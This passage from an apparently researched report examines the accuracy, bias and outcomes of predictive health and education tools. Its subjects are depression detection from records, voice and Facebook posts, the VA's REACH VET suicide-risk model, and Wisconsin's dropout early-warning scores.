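Outside pregnancy, depression is rarer over any short period, so a far smaller share of flags are correct. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict the Onset of Depression*, used the past records of nearly two million adults at American community health centres. About 1 percent received a new diagnosis of major depression. The AUC of 0.76 was higher than Boston's, but only 2.55 percent of flags, or one in 39, were correct. Chen and colleagues found no significant racial or sex bias, though they too measured bias against diagnoses.

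A flag from either method helps a patient only if effective care follows. One Australian tool for the general population sorted patients by their risk of continuing depression and matched each group to a treatment. *Perinatal Identification, Referral, and Integrated Management for Improving Depression* reports that the tool's users had fewer symptoms than a control group after three months. No perinatal prediction model has yet produced a similar result.

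## Detecting depression in speech and social media posts

Models built on health records work only for people with detailed records. Speech and writing are available for almost everyone, and some clinicians hope they will reveal depression in patients who give guarded answers to a questionnaire. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from research tests.

### From a voice or a post to a score

Depression can slow a person's speech, lengthen the pauses and flatten the pitch. An acoustic model analyses the sound of speech and ignores the words. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, calculated 375 measurements for each recording in a study of pregnant women. These measurements covered how the sound divides between high and low frequencies, how long the speaker talks and pauses, and how much pitch and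 loudness waver from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next (jitter and shimmer). A logistic regression then used the 20 most informative. Pitch alone is a poor indicator of depression. *The Role of Voice Acoustics in Depression Assessment*, a 2026 analysis that pools earlier studies, found that the average pitch of people with depression was only 1.82 hertz lower than that of other people, a difference that could be due to chance.

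Some text models count words such as "I" and "my", which depressed people tend to use more often, or clusters of words that often occur together, such as "worthless" and "crap". Others use a language model such as BERT to convert a whole passage into a list of numbers. BERT has learned how words are used in context from a large body of text.

The model learns which numerical features of speech or posts go with a high score on a questionnaire, most often the PHQ-9. Respondents rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression, and 10 is the usual cut-off for further assessment. Researchers who cannot follow up a worrying answer often drop the last question, about suicidal thoughts, and call the shorter version the PHQ-8.

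A questionnaire score, like a diagnosis code, is a proxy label for depression. Wiley and colleagues cite pooled studies that compared the PHQ-9 questionnaire with a clinician's structured interview. A cutoff of 10 or more missed 15 percent of the people the interview identified as depressed and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the others.

### Recorded calls at an American health insurer

The largest test on everyday conversations used calls between health plan members and the case managers who coordinate their care. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) started with 2,086 calls recorded between 2019 and 2023 at Highmark Health, an insurer and hospital group in Pittsburgh. In each call, the case manager read out the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. Of the 2,007 calls left after exclusions, the researchers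 used 1,336 to adjust an existing commercial model and held back 671 for a final test, in which the team running the model did not see the questionnaire scores.

The model combines a neural network that processes the member's voice directly, without preselected measurements, with a second part that works from a transcript. A weighted sum of their outputs gives an estimated PHQ-8 total. Annotators first found the part of each call that contained the questionnaire, covered the sound with white noise and deleted the text. But the transcript model still received both sides of the rest of the conversation. A case manager who had just heard worrying answers may have gone on to discuss treatment, so some of the accuracy could come from the case manager's reaction rather than the member's speech.

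In the final test, the model's AUC was 0.81 for telling members with a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more from the others. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it missed 28 percent of the members who scored 10 or more and wrongly flagged 28 percent of the rest. That threshold comes from the test results themselves, whereas a clinic would have to fix one in advance and might do slightly worse. Precision works out at about 77 percent, but it is that high only because 56 percent of these members scored 10 or more. Most of them were already talking to a mental health case manager. The questionnaire's errors also add to the model's. If the two are unrelated, the model would miss about 35 percent of the people a clinician would diagnose and flag about 35 percent of those without depression.

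The result is weaker as an estimate of severity. The predicted total was wrong by 4.06 points on average, while giving every member the group's average score would have produced an error of only about 5 points. Karlin and colleagues consider the 4.06-point error strong performance because it is less than the width of one severity band.

Karlin and colleagues' figures suggest that the model's performance varied with social vulnerability, which they estimated from the member's postcode, although they conclude that it was consistent across age, sex and vulnerability. Agreement in this table means how closely predicted and actual scores match, where 1 is perfect.

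| Social vulnerability | Members in final test | Agreement | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 150 | 0.61 | 3.8 |
| Low to middle | 306 | 0.54 | 4.0 |
| Middle to high | 162 | 0.47 | 4.2 |
| Highest | 51 | 0.44 | 4.6 |

They attribute most of the low values to small samples. But agreement also fell in the 1,336 calls used for development, from 0.61 in the least vulnerable group to 0.46 in the most vulnerable. By age, it was lowest for members between 40 and 64 (0.47) and highest for those 65 and over (0.61). It was almost the same for women and men.

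The paper reports the same AUC of 0.81, and the same 28 percent rate for both misses and false alarms, for all 11 subgroups in the final test, although the smallest had 51 members and the largest 561. Chance alone should have made these figures differ, so they are probably the overall result repeated. The study therefore has no usable comparison of error rates between groups.

Highmark had no data on members' race or ethnicity, so the study has no results by race. It also has no results by language. Karlin and colleagues meant to exclude calls made through an interpreter, but some were among the roughly 3 percent of recordings that should have been excluded.

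The Richard King Mellon Foundation, a private charity, paid for the research. Three of the seven researchers worked for Ellipsis Health, which owns the model and carried out the analysis. Highmark is a private organisation. Karlin and colleagues do not report whether any members had publicly funded cover, but some probably did, since nearly a quarter were 65 or older, the age at which most Americans qualify for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme.

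### One voice tool, two questionnaires

Kintsugi, a start-up in Berkeley, California, tried to bring a voice-only tool to market. According to Healio's *AI-based biomarker tool may serve as a promising aid for depression screening* (2025), people answered the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds, and the software analysed their hesitations, pauses and rhythm. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Moderate to Severe Depression*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on 14,898 adults in the United States and Canada and found a miss rate of 29 percent and a false positive rate of 26 percent against the PHQ-9. For another 20 percent of cases the tool gave no clear result and recommended an assessment by a clinician.

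In Mazur and colleagues' supplement, women account for 78 percent of the false alarms and 66 percent of the misses, and men for 20 and 32 percent. Because depression is usually more common among women, they would make up a larger share of the misses than of the false alarms if the error rates were the same for both sexes. The opposite pattern suggests that the tool had a higher false alarm rate for women, a higher miss rate for men, or both.

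The US National Science Foundation funded the study, but Kintsugi kept full control of the data and the decision to publish. According to AI Directory, the company announced in February 2026 that it was closing its commercial business because it could not get timely clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. Kintsugi also released its models to the public.

Wiley and colleagues then tested one of the released models, trained on calls from about 35,000 people, without adjusting it. On recorded interviews with adults from the general population, its AUC was about 0.71. On recordings of women about 22 weeks pregnant, it was 0.51 against the PHQ-8, which is no better than guessing, and 0.65 against a modified Edinburgh scale that the same women filled in. The PHQ-8 includes questions about tiredness, sleep and appetite, which pregnancy can change even in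 women who are not depressed, while the Edinburgh scale concentrates on mood. The model's scores rose with crying, sadness and feeling overwhelmed, but not with physical symptoms.

This explanation is tentative, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and only the link with crying held up after they corrected for the number of tests. A new model they trained on the pregnant women's voices, combined with data about their neighbourhoods, also did no better than guessing. A service for pregnant women could not have relied on the accuracy Kintsugi's model had achieved elsewhere.

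### Facebook posts by Black and white Americans

In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) tested whether the written signs of depression are the same for Black and white Americans. They recruited 868 people, half of them Black and half white, and the two groups were similar in age and proportion of women. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and shared Facebook status updates they had already posted. The US National Institutes of Health helped fund the work.

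Use of "I", "me" and "my" rose with the severity of depression among white participants but not among Black participants, although Black participants used these words more often overall and their use varied about as much from person to person. Of 23 clusters of negative words linked to depression in the whole sample, five, including those expressing worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were linked to it only among white participants.

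The researchers then trained one model on each group's posts, using similar amounts of text, and tested each model on people from both groups whose posts were not used to train it. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Posts used for training | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
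| White participants' | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A version that used BERT showed the same pattern with lower correlations. Even at the highest correlation, 0.39, the posts accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation in white participants' scores, which is too little to judge an individual. For Black participants, the posts accounted for under 2 percent.

Collecting more data from the group that fares worse, the usual remedy for such a gap, helps when a model has had too few examples to set its weights reliably, but not when its inputs don't change with the outcome. Suppose a model's only input is how often a person writes "I". Among white participants, more records would give a more precise estimate of how usage rises with depression, but among Black participants they would only confirm that it doesn't rise. A model trained on Black participants' records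 would therefore give them all roughly the same score, depressed or not. Training one model on both groups could be worse. It would learn from the white participants that "I" signals depression, and would then tend to give Black participants higher scores because they use the word more.

A far larger collection of text might still help by revealing weaker signals, because each model in the study learned from only a few hundred people. But a model trained on a similar amount of text from white participants reached 0.39, so a shortage of Black participants cannot be the whole explanation.

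Relying on Facebook posts may be part of the problem. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that people who face prejudice have good reason to keep signs of mental illness out of public posts. He expects private messages, everyday conversation and therapy to reveal more, and newer language models trained on far more text to make better use of that material. He did not test this. Rai and colleagues had suggested that tone or speech rate might indicate depression in Black speakers, and voice models measure both. The Highmark calls could have been used to test that suggestion if the insurer had recorded members' race.

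### How often researchers look for bias

Rai and colleagues are unusual in comparing groups. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviews 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models to detect mental health conditions in text. Nearly three quarters dealt with depression, and two thirds used posts from social media or online forums.

The reviewers divided model-building into five steps: choosing the problem, collecting data, defining the outcome, developing the model and planning for its use. They looked for any remark about bias or clinical usefulness at each step. They found at least one in 164 studies, but only 41 studies (20.4 percent) mentioned these issues at three or more steps, and five did so at every step. A passing mention was enough to count, so even fewer studies investigated these problems. The most common topic was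 a technical one, having too few examples of one outcome.

Only 11 studies reported participants' race, ethnicity or cultural background, and only 17 stated that trained clinicians had supplied the labels. One popular dataset counts Reddit users as depressed if they wrote that they had been diagnosed. Its comparison group includes some people who post in a depression forum without mentioning a diagnosis. A model trained on this data learns to recognise people who write about their diagnosis rather than everyone who is depressed.

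Bleuze and colleagues found no rigorous test of any of these systems in a clinic, and they know of none used in routine care. Most of the studies used BERT or similar models, which are now old. Newer models may predict better, but they cannot make up for missing information about who was ill or which groups people belonged to.

### What a public service would need to know

A public service would first need error rates for the people it serves, in the languages they speak. These should be measured against a clinician's interview, using a threshold chosen beforehand. Wiley and colleagues recommend that every validation state the population, speaking task and questionnaire, because changing any of them may change the result. They also suggest aiming for the PHQ-9's own error rates of about 15 percent, which none of the tools described here comes near.

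A service would need about 310 people with depression in each group to measure a miss rate of 28 percent to within five points. The Highmark test had only 51 members in its most vulnerable group, including those without depression.

The service would also need to show that the tool improves on asking the questions directly. Karlin and colleagues found that the PHQ-9 took up nearly 20 percent of the time on each call, so a tool that replaced it could free case managers for other work. But the time saved would matter little if patients then received worse care, which only a trial could establish. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, a researcher on the Facebook study, told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that such models should at most identify people for follow-up by a clinician, and only with their informed consent. Highmark's members had agreed to recording for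 quality and training, and Karlin and colleagues advise asking for explicit consent in future.

Singapore has the clearest example of a public pilot. National Healthcare Group's *New AI tool and community intervention programme to detect and manage early* (2024) announced SoundKeepers, a three-year project involving more than 600 people aged 55 and over. The group runs public clinics and hospitals, and the Lien Foundation, a charity, is providing $5.6 million. Researchers record each person talking or reading aloud for several minutes at public clinics and use the recordings to build a voice model. The model will rely mainly on acoustic measurements because older Singaporeans speak many languages. It did not exist when the project began, and the partners have yet to report its accuracy.

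The Singapore project targets subsyndromal depression, meaning symptoms too mild for a diagnosis, which affects 13.4 percent of people over 60 living in the community. If its model had the same error rates as the Highmark model, about 28 percent of its flags would be correct, and milder symptoms are probably harder to detect. A mistaken flag should do little harm, since it leads to a 24-week programme of classes, social activities and befriending. The project includes a randomised trial with 300 people who already have subsyndromal depression, so the trial can test whether the programme helps but not whether the voice model finds the right people for it.

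## The US veterans' suicide-risk model

Since 2017 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has scored its patients for suicide risk every month at all of its medical facilities, through a programme called REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment). Although it predicts suicide rather than depression, it is the best guide to what a national depression model might achieve, because a government uses it routinely and has studied what happened to the patients.

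### How a veteran gets onto the list

Scientists from the VA and the National Institute of Mental Health began work on the model in 2013, partly because asking patients about suicidal thoughts missed too many of those at risk. According to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a slide presentation by John McCarthy, one of the model's developers, 72 percent of suicides occurred among patients whose answers to the last question of the PHQ-9 had raised no concern.

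The developers collected monthly records from 2009 to 2011 for every patient who died by suicide and for 1 percent of those who survived the month. Their first model was a logistic regression with 381 inputs. Ronald Kessler of Harvard Medical School then helped cut the inputs to 61 with a penalised regression, which shrinks the inputs' weights during training so that those that add little drop out. The smaller model predicted at least as well as the first.

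*Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists all 61 of the model's inputs. They include age, sex, race, marital status, homelessness, prescriptions, psychiatric hospital stays, emergency visits, and suicide attempts in the past one, six and 18 months. They also include physical illnesses such as diabetes and head and neck cancer. Two inputs apply only to men and raise the scores of those who are divorced or widowed.

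Each month the model scores everyone who has had VA care in the past two years, about six million people, for their risk of suicide in the next 30 days. It flags the top 0.1 percent at each facility, so a patient at one hospital can be flagged with a score that would be too low at another. The seven facilities GAO studied each had between 16 and 46 flagged patients in June 2021. Nationally, the model flags about 6,700 patients a month.

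A coordinator at each facility has a week to open the list, find a suitable clinician for each veteran and notify that clinician. The clinician then has another week to review the veteran's record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments, and to get in touch. The clinician must tell the veteran about the raised statistical risk and discuss further care, which the veteran can decline. Clinicians tried to contact 43 percent of flagged patients in March 2017 and 86 percent in December 2018. VA officials told GAO that the figure had reached 99 percent by June 2022.

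The model flags many of the same veterans month after month. GAO counted 351,234 flags between February 2017 and June 2021 for 98,814 veterans, more than 1,400 of whom were flagged over 20 times. Clinicians do not have to call a veteran again after a repeat flag. Officials at all seven facilities told GAO that they already knew most of the flagged veterans as patients. However, 76 percent of the veterans had no earlier high-risk alert, which clinicians add to a patient's record on their own judgement. The model therefore mostly identifies people whom staff know but have not marked as high-risk.

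### What a correct flag means

The best estimate of what would happen to flagged patients without the programme comes from the years before it began. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) applied the model to records from March 2014 to December 2015 and found that it would have flagged 36,602 patients. These patients received ordinary VA care, and 92 of them, or about 2.5 in every 1,000, died by suicide within six months.

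In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) tested the model on records from five months of 2018. They used the model's own 30-day time frame and also counted suicide attempts.

| What counts as a correct flag | Period after the flag | Flagged patients | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide (2014–15, before the programme) | 6 months | 36,602 | 92 | 0.25% |
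| Suicide (2018, monthly average) | 30 days | 6,276 | 3.4 | 0.05% |
| Suicide or attempt (2018, monthly average) | 30 days | 6,276 | 325 | 5.2% |

In 2018 the model flagged about 1,850 patients for each one who died within 30 days. Its false positive rate was 0.1 percent, but only 179 of about six million patients died by suicide in an average month. Even if it had flagged everyone who died, it would have raised about 34 false alarms for every correct flag, because it flagged far more patients than died.

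The VA prefers to describe the model by how much higher the risk is among the patients it flags. In the original test, the suicide rate among the 0.1 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk was 30 times the rate among all patients. Harris and colleagues found a rate 19 times that of everyone else, with a margin of error from 12 to 31. That range includes the original figure, so the model may not have got worse. For attempts and deaths together, the rate was 170 times as high. About one flagged patient in 19 attempted or died by suicide within 30 days, compared with one in 2,800 of all patients. Some of that difference may come from better record-keeping, since staff are more likely to hear of an attempt by someone they are watching. Even so, most clinicians would want to know about a group at this level of risk, although very few flagged patients die by suicide.

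In 2018, 98.1 percent of the patients who died by suicide were not on the model's high-risk list in the month they died. If outreach had prevented every suicide within 30 days of a flag, it would have saved about 41 of the roughly 2,150 patients who died by suicide that year. The VA accepted in its 2018 strategy that outreach to small high-risk groups cannot significantly reduce the overall suicide rate. In *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025), Kessler told Government Executive that a different model, applied only to recently hospitalised veterans, would reach three times as many of the people who go on to die by suicide, for the same money and effort.

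The model also cannot score veterans who do not use VA care. About 60 percent of veterans who die by suicide had received no VA care in the two years before their death, according to VA figures in Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI suicide prevention tools aren't meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025). FOX 5 DC's *VA releases annual veteran suicide prevention report, prevention remains top clinical priority* (2026) reports that the VA's annual report for 2026 shows suicide rates falling among veterans enrolled in VA care and rising among the rest. The model's list contains about 2 percent of the patients who die, so it cannot account for much of that difference.

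The model's misses matter less if veterans can get care without being flagged. Evan Carey, who leads the VA's National Artificial Intelligence Institute, told a House hearing in September 2025 that they can (*AI-based suicide prevention efforts at VA always have human involvement, official says*, Government Executive, 2025). The VA also screens its patients for suicide risk at least once a year.

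### Whether the outreach helped

A simple before-and-after comparison would make the programme look more effective than it is. Veterans tend to enter the list in a bad period, often after a suicide attempt or a hospital stay, and many would improve without a phone call (regression to the mean).

McCarthy and colleagues addressed this with a triple-differences design on 173,313 patients. For each patient, they compared the six months after entering the list with the six months before. They then compared the 40,816 patients flagged between March 2017 and December 2018 with those the model would have flagged in 2014 and 2015. Finally, they subtracted the changes among patients just below the cut-off, in the next 0.2 percent of scores, who did not get the outreach in either period. The table shows the calculation for suicide attempts. Each figure is the percentage-point change in the share of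 patients with a documented attempt.

| Period | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15, before the programme | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| 2017–18, during the programme | −10 | −4 | −6 |

Attempts fell in every group because of regression to the mean. Among flagged patients, they fell by 2 points more than expected once the programme was running. After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues put the extra fall at 5 points, which is the "5 percent reduction" that the VA and others usually quote. The flagged patients in the two periods had almost the same average age, and the share of men differed by one point, so age and sex can hardly explain why the estimate more than doubled. The statistical model used for the adjustment is a more likely cause, and the 2-point figure is safer to quote.

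The effects on care were small but mostly favourable. For every 100 flagged patients, the programme was associated with about 31 more completed outpatient appointments, eight fewer psychiatric admissions and three fewer days with an emergency visit over six months. Among patients without a recent safety plan (a list of coping strategies that a veteran draws up with a clinician), 16.8 percent of those flagged received one, up from 12.8 percent before the programme. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change.

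McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths. During the programme, 84 of 30,288 flagged patients (0.28 percent) died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.25 percent before it. They calculated that they would have needed about 430,000 patients to detect a 10 percent fall, but had causes of death for about 150,000.

The design can rule out regression to the mean and changes that affected both tiers of patients equally, such as better recording of attempts across the system. It cannot rule out a change between 2015 and 2017 that affected only the highest-risk patients, such as another VA effort aimed at them. It also assumes that, without the programme, the gap between the tiers would have changed in the same way in both periods. When the researchers checked this assumption in the years before patients entered the list, it held only for the appointment measures. For the other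 outcomes, including attempts, the departures from it were close to zero, but so was the estimated effect on attempts.

Counting every flagged patient, whether or not staff reached them, probably also made the programme look less effective than it was. Staff reached about 32 percent of flagged patients in March 2017 and about 61 percent in December 2018. Closer attention to patients may also have made the programme look less effective, by bringing to light attempts that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The study cannot show which part of the programme worked, or whether clinicians choosing patients without a model would have done as well. Most of the researchers worked for the VA, and McCarthy had helped to build the model.

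A later VA study, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), examined deaths over a longer period. It used a similar design and 266,246 observations, following patients flagged up to June 2021 for up to two years. The programme was associated with a suicide risk 1.18 times as high after six months, 1.25 times as high after 12 months and 0.92 times as high after 24. All three estimates are compatible with no effect, and the last is compatible with anything from a 32 percent fall to a 24 percent rise. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10 percent difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients. GAO's count implies that the model adds only about 22,000 new people a year to its lists, so more years of the same data will not soon be enough to detect such a difference.

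Harris and colleagues suggest that the model's inaccuracy may partly explain why deaths did not fall. The inaccuracy does make an effect hard to see, because so few of the flagged patients would have died even without the programme. But the evaluations followed only patients at or near the top of the list, so the thousands of deaths the model missed did not affect their results. Dent and colleagues offer another explanation. People who die by suicide tend to be older, more often male and in poorer physical health than those who survive an attempt, so a programme that prevents attempts may help them less.

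A randomised trial would be much more convincing. In 2022 the VA had a proposal for a trial to compare outreach with no outreach for high-risk patients, and in particular to test whether calls help those who have drifted away from care. McCarthy's presentation, from after June 2025, still cites only the two non-randomised evaluations.

### The dispute over sex, race and missing risk factors

In March 2024 the non-profit Disabled American Veterans criticised the model for leaving out military sexual trauma, meaning sexual assault or harassment during service. In May The Markup published *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), an investigation by The Fuller Project, a newsroom that covers women's issues. It reported that the model favoured white men and gave extra weight to divorced and widowed men but to no group of women. It also reported that the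 model left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner, both of which are linked to suicide among women veterans. About one woman in three and one man in 50 tell a VA clinician that they experienced military sexual trauma. Between 2020 and 2021 the suicide rate rose by 24 percent among women veterans and by 6 percent among men.

Matthew Miller, then the VA's director of suicide prevention, replied that the developers had considered military sexual trauma among hundreds of variables but left it out because it was not one of the strongest predictors. He said divorce and widowhood predicted suicide for men but not for women. In October 2024 a VA official said in Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) that the model prioritises whoever is at highest risk, although being male raises the score.

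This reply correctly describes how the model works but does not answer the criticism. Penalised regression selects a small set of inputs that predicts well for all patients together. Women are a small minority of VA patients, so an input that predicts suicide mainly among women improves the overall fit very little, even if it is a strong predictor for them. An input can also be dropped because others carry the same information, as a depression diagnosis may for a woman who was assaulted. The VA has warned that a factor's absence from the model does not mean it is unrelated to suicide.

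The model's inputs alone cannot show whether it missed women or minority veterans more often. Women were 7 percent of the patients flagged in 2017 and 2018, and they are now about 9 percent of the people the VA serves. Their lower share of flags is not evidence of error, because male veterans have a higher suicide rate. Comparing miss rates would not help much either. The model misses 98 percent of deaths overall, so its miss rate for women can be at most two percentage points above the average.

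A more useful test is calibration within each sex and racial group. GAO listed a VA study of the model's performance by age, sex and race as under way in April 2022. The VA said in October 2024 that it had tested whether the model's estimates were fair across groups, but its statement gave no figures. The VA had also refused to give data on flagged veterans to the Fuller Project without a formal records request.

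Veterans who have been in contact with the VA's services for people in jail, in court or leaving prison are a high-risk group. They make up 0.8 percent of patients and 11.8 percent of the model's flags, although the model has no input for involvement with the courts or prisons. Harris and colleagues found that the model missed 82 percent of suicides in this group, compared with 98 percent overall, but the 82 percent figure is based on an average of 3.4 deaths a month.

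### The revised model

The VA had hoped to replace the model in early 2025. REACH VET 2.0 went into use that June, according to McCarthy's presentation. It adds military sexual trauma and partner violence as risk factors and, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), drops race and ethnicity. Wisconsin's graduation scores also used race as an input.

According to Miller, race raised the scores of white men in the first REACH VET model. Removing it should therefore shift some flags to minority veterans, possibly away from patients at higher risk. This is probably the opposite of the effect Kerlikowske and colleagues found for breast cancer, where removing race made the model miss more Black women.

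The new model is also much larger. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, a summary of the developers' paper in *BMJ Mental Health*, describes 650 inputs, including facts about the area where a veteran lives. The developers built an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, from the records of more than seven million veterans from 2016 to 2019. The summary reports that version 2.0 finds more cases, concentrates risk more strongly and performs equitably across demographic groups, but gives no numbers. From 2017 on, the records include patients whom the first model had flagged and staff had helped. If this help had prevented many deaths, the new model would have learned to underestimate the risk of similar patients. The evaluations found no sign that it had, so the distortion is probably small.

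All the published error rates and both outcome studies concern the first model. Charles Worthington, the VA's chief AI officer, told the House hearing in September 2025 that REACH VET had identified more than 130,000 veterans and was "reducing suicide attempts". That claim rests on the 2021 evaluation. In November 2025 Congress passed a funding law that encourages the VA to use predictive models for suicide prevention.

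The new model's trauma input depends on what veterans have told their clinicians, so it does not raise the score of a woman who has told nobody about her trauma. Anonymous surveys suggest that more than two-thirds of women veterans may have experienced military sexual trauma, twice the share who report it to the VA.

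## State graduation scores in Wisconsin and Nevada

Early warning systems, which are meant to identify pupils who may not finish high school, spread through American schools after 2007. Two pilot studies in Chicago and Philadelphia had shown that many future dropouts can be identified early from poor attendance, bad behaviour and failing marks. By the 2014–15 school year, 52 percent of the schools that answered a federal survey had such a system. Two states went further. Wisconsin trained models to score every pupil in the middle grades and showed the results to school staff. Nevada uses a software company's score to decide how much money schools receive. Both systems have been in routine use, but only Wisconsin's predictions have been checked against what happened to the pupils.

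### How Wisconsin scored its pupils

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. At the start of each school year, DEWS estimated how likely each public-school pupil in grades five to eight was to finish high school within four years. High-school counsellors, its main users, sorted pupils entering grade nine by their DEWS scores from grade eight. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied the system in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, using the department's data and models.

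The models had more than 40 inputs. Some described the pupil, including state test scores, attendance, disciplinary record, gender, race and whether family income qualified the pupil for a subsidised lunch. Others described the school, including its size and the share of pupils who were not White. Every year the department trained a new ensemble for each grade, combining gradient-boosted trees with random forests, which average many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. It trained each ensemble on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes, so the grade-eight model for 2020–21 used data on pupils who had been in grade eight between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

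A DEWS score is a chance of success, so a low number means high risk. The department set its threshold at 0.785 to put a workable number of pupils in each category, then allowed for a margin of error on each score. Pupils got a red label (high risk) if the whole margin lay below the threshold, green (low risk) if it lay above, and yellow (moderate risk) if it straddled the threshold. The margin was supposed to reflect how uncertain each prediction was, but it was about 0.03 for nearly every pupil. Red therefore meant a score below roughly 0.755 and green a score above roughly 0.815.

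The department recommended that schools attend first to pupils labelled red, but left schools to decide whether to offer help such as tutoring or counselling. Staff had to log on to a state website to see the scores, and between 2018 and 2021 about two thirds of districts did so at least once a year. Use was heavier in large districts with low graduation rates.

### How often a red label was wrong

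Perdomo and colleagues compared the grade-eight predictions for about 215,000 pupils with the pupils' later outcomes. The AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 an earlier study of the system had estimated but good enough to sort pupils usefully. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Label | Share of pupils | Graduated on time | Late or non-graduates per 1,000 pupils scored |
|---|---|---|---|
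| Red | 11% | just under 70% | about 33 |
| Yellow | 6% | 83% | about 10 |
| Green | 83% | nearly 97% | about 25 |

If a flag means a red label, precision was about 30 percent, meaning that about 30 percent of flagged pupils failed to graduate on time. That is three times the state's base rate of around 10 percent. The miss rate was just over half, because that share of the late or non-graduates had a yellow or green label. It may have been higher, because the table implies that only 7 percent of pupils failed to graduate on time, which is below the state figure.

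The scores were poor estimates of a pupil's probability of graduating on time. White pupils with a score of about 0.35 graduated on time in 80 percent of cases. Perdomo and colleagues call this error benign because schools used the scores to rank pupils, and pupils with higher scores did graduate more often. But a counsellor who read 0.35 as a probability would have wrongly thought such a pupil unlikely to graduate on time.

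### False alarms by race

In 2021 the department analysed the system's fairness internally. The news site The Markup later obtained the results and summarised its investigation in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). The "false alarm rate" was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils than for White pupils.

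The Markup explained this rate as how often pupils whom the system expected not to graduate on time did so after all. Read literally, that is the share of red labels that are wrong, or 100 percent minus precision, but the rate cannot be measuring that. In 2019–20, 75 percent of Black pupils in Wisconsin graduated on time, and those with red labels must have done worse, so at most about 75 percent of the red labels given to Black pupils could be wrong. A gap of 42 points would then put the figure for White pupils at 33 percent or less. Yet about 70 percent of all red labels were wrong, which would be possible only if at least four in five went to Black pupils. Perdomo and colleagues also found the opposite pattern, with White pupils graduating more often than others at any given score.

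The measure must therefore be the false positive rate, the share of on-time graduates whom the system had flagged. Counting only red labels, the rate for all pupils is about 8 percent. The rate for White pupils was probably no higher, so the rate for Black pupils was probably between 42 and 50 percent. If the department's analysts also counted only red labels, nearly half of the Black pupils who finished school on time had entered it with one.

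Perdomo and colleagues describe a second disparity, which seems to contradict the first. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80 percent, White pupils had scores of about 0.35 and non-White pupils had scores of about 0.60. A school working up from the lowest score would reach the White pupils first, although both groups needed help equally. Both scores are low enough for a red label, so the disparity affected the order of the list more than who was on it.

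Both findings can be true because graduation rates differ so much between the groups. More than 94 percent of White pupils graduated on time, so few of them had low scores and few of those who graduated had a red label. Black pupils had low scores far more often, and since most of them graduated anyway, many of their red labels were false alarms. The system still underestimated the risk of non-White pupils compared with White pupils who had the same score. Which disparity does more harm depends on what a red label leads to. If it brings tutoring, non-White pupils lose out because they get lower priority than their risk warrants, but if it mainly lowers teachers' expectations, Black pupils who would have graduated suffer most.

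Students who spoke to The Markup were surprised to learn that the system existed. Christopher Lyons, a Black student who graduated in Kenosha in 2022, said, "It makes the students of color feel like they're separated." The department defended its approach, telling PBS Wisconsin that it used the past to predict the future in order to change course in the present.

The use of race as an input also raised a legal question. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital-rights organisation, told The Markup that governments may take race into account only in a way "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropouts is such an interest, but a state would struggle to defend using race for that purpose if the labels did not prevent any. Removing race might not have made the errors more even. Including it probably lowered the scores of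 non-White pupils, in which case leaving it out would have pushed them still further back in the queue.

### Whether the label helped anyone

Because the labels changed at fixed scores, Perdomo and colleagues could test the labels' effect with a regression discontinuity. They compared pupils whose scores were within 0.01 of each cut-off, in districts whose staff logged on at least once a year.

| Change of label | Pupils near the cut-off | Estimated effect on on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
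|---|---|---|---|
| Green to yellow | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Yellow to red | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

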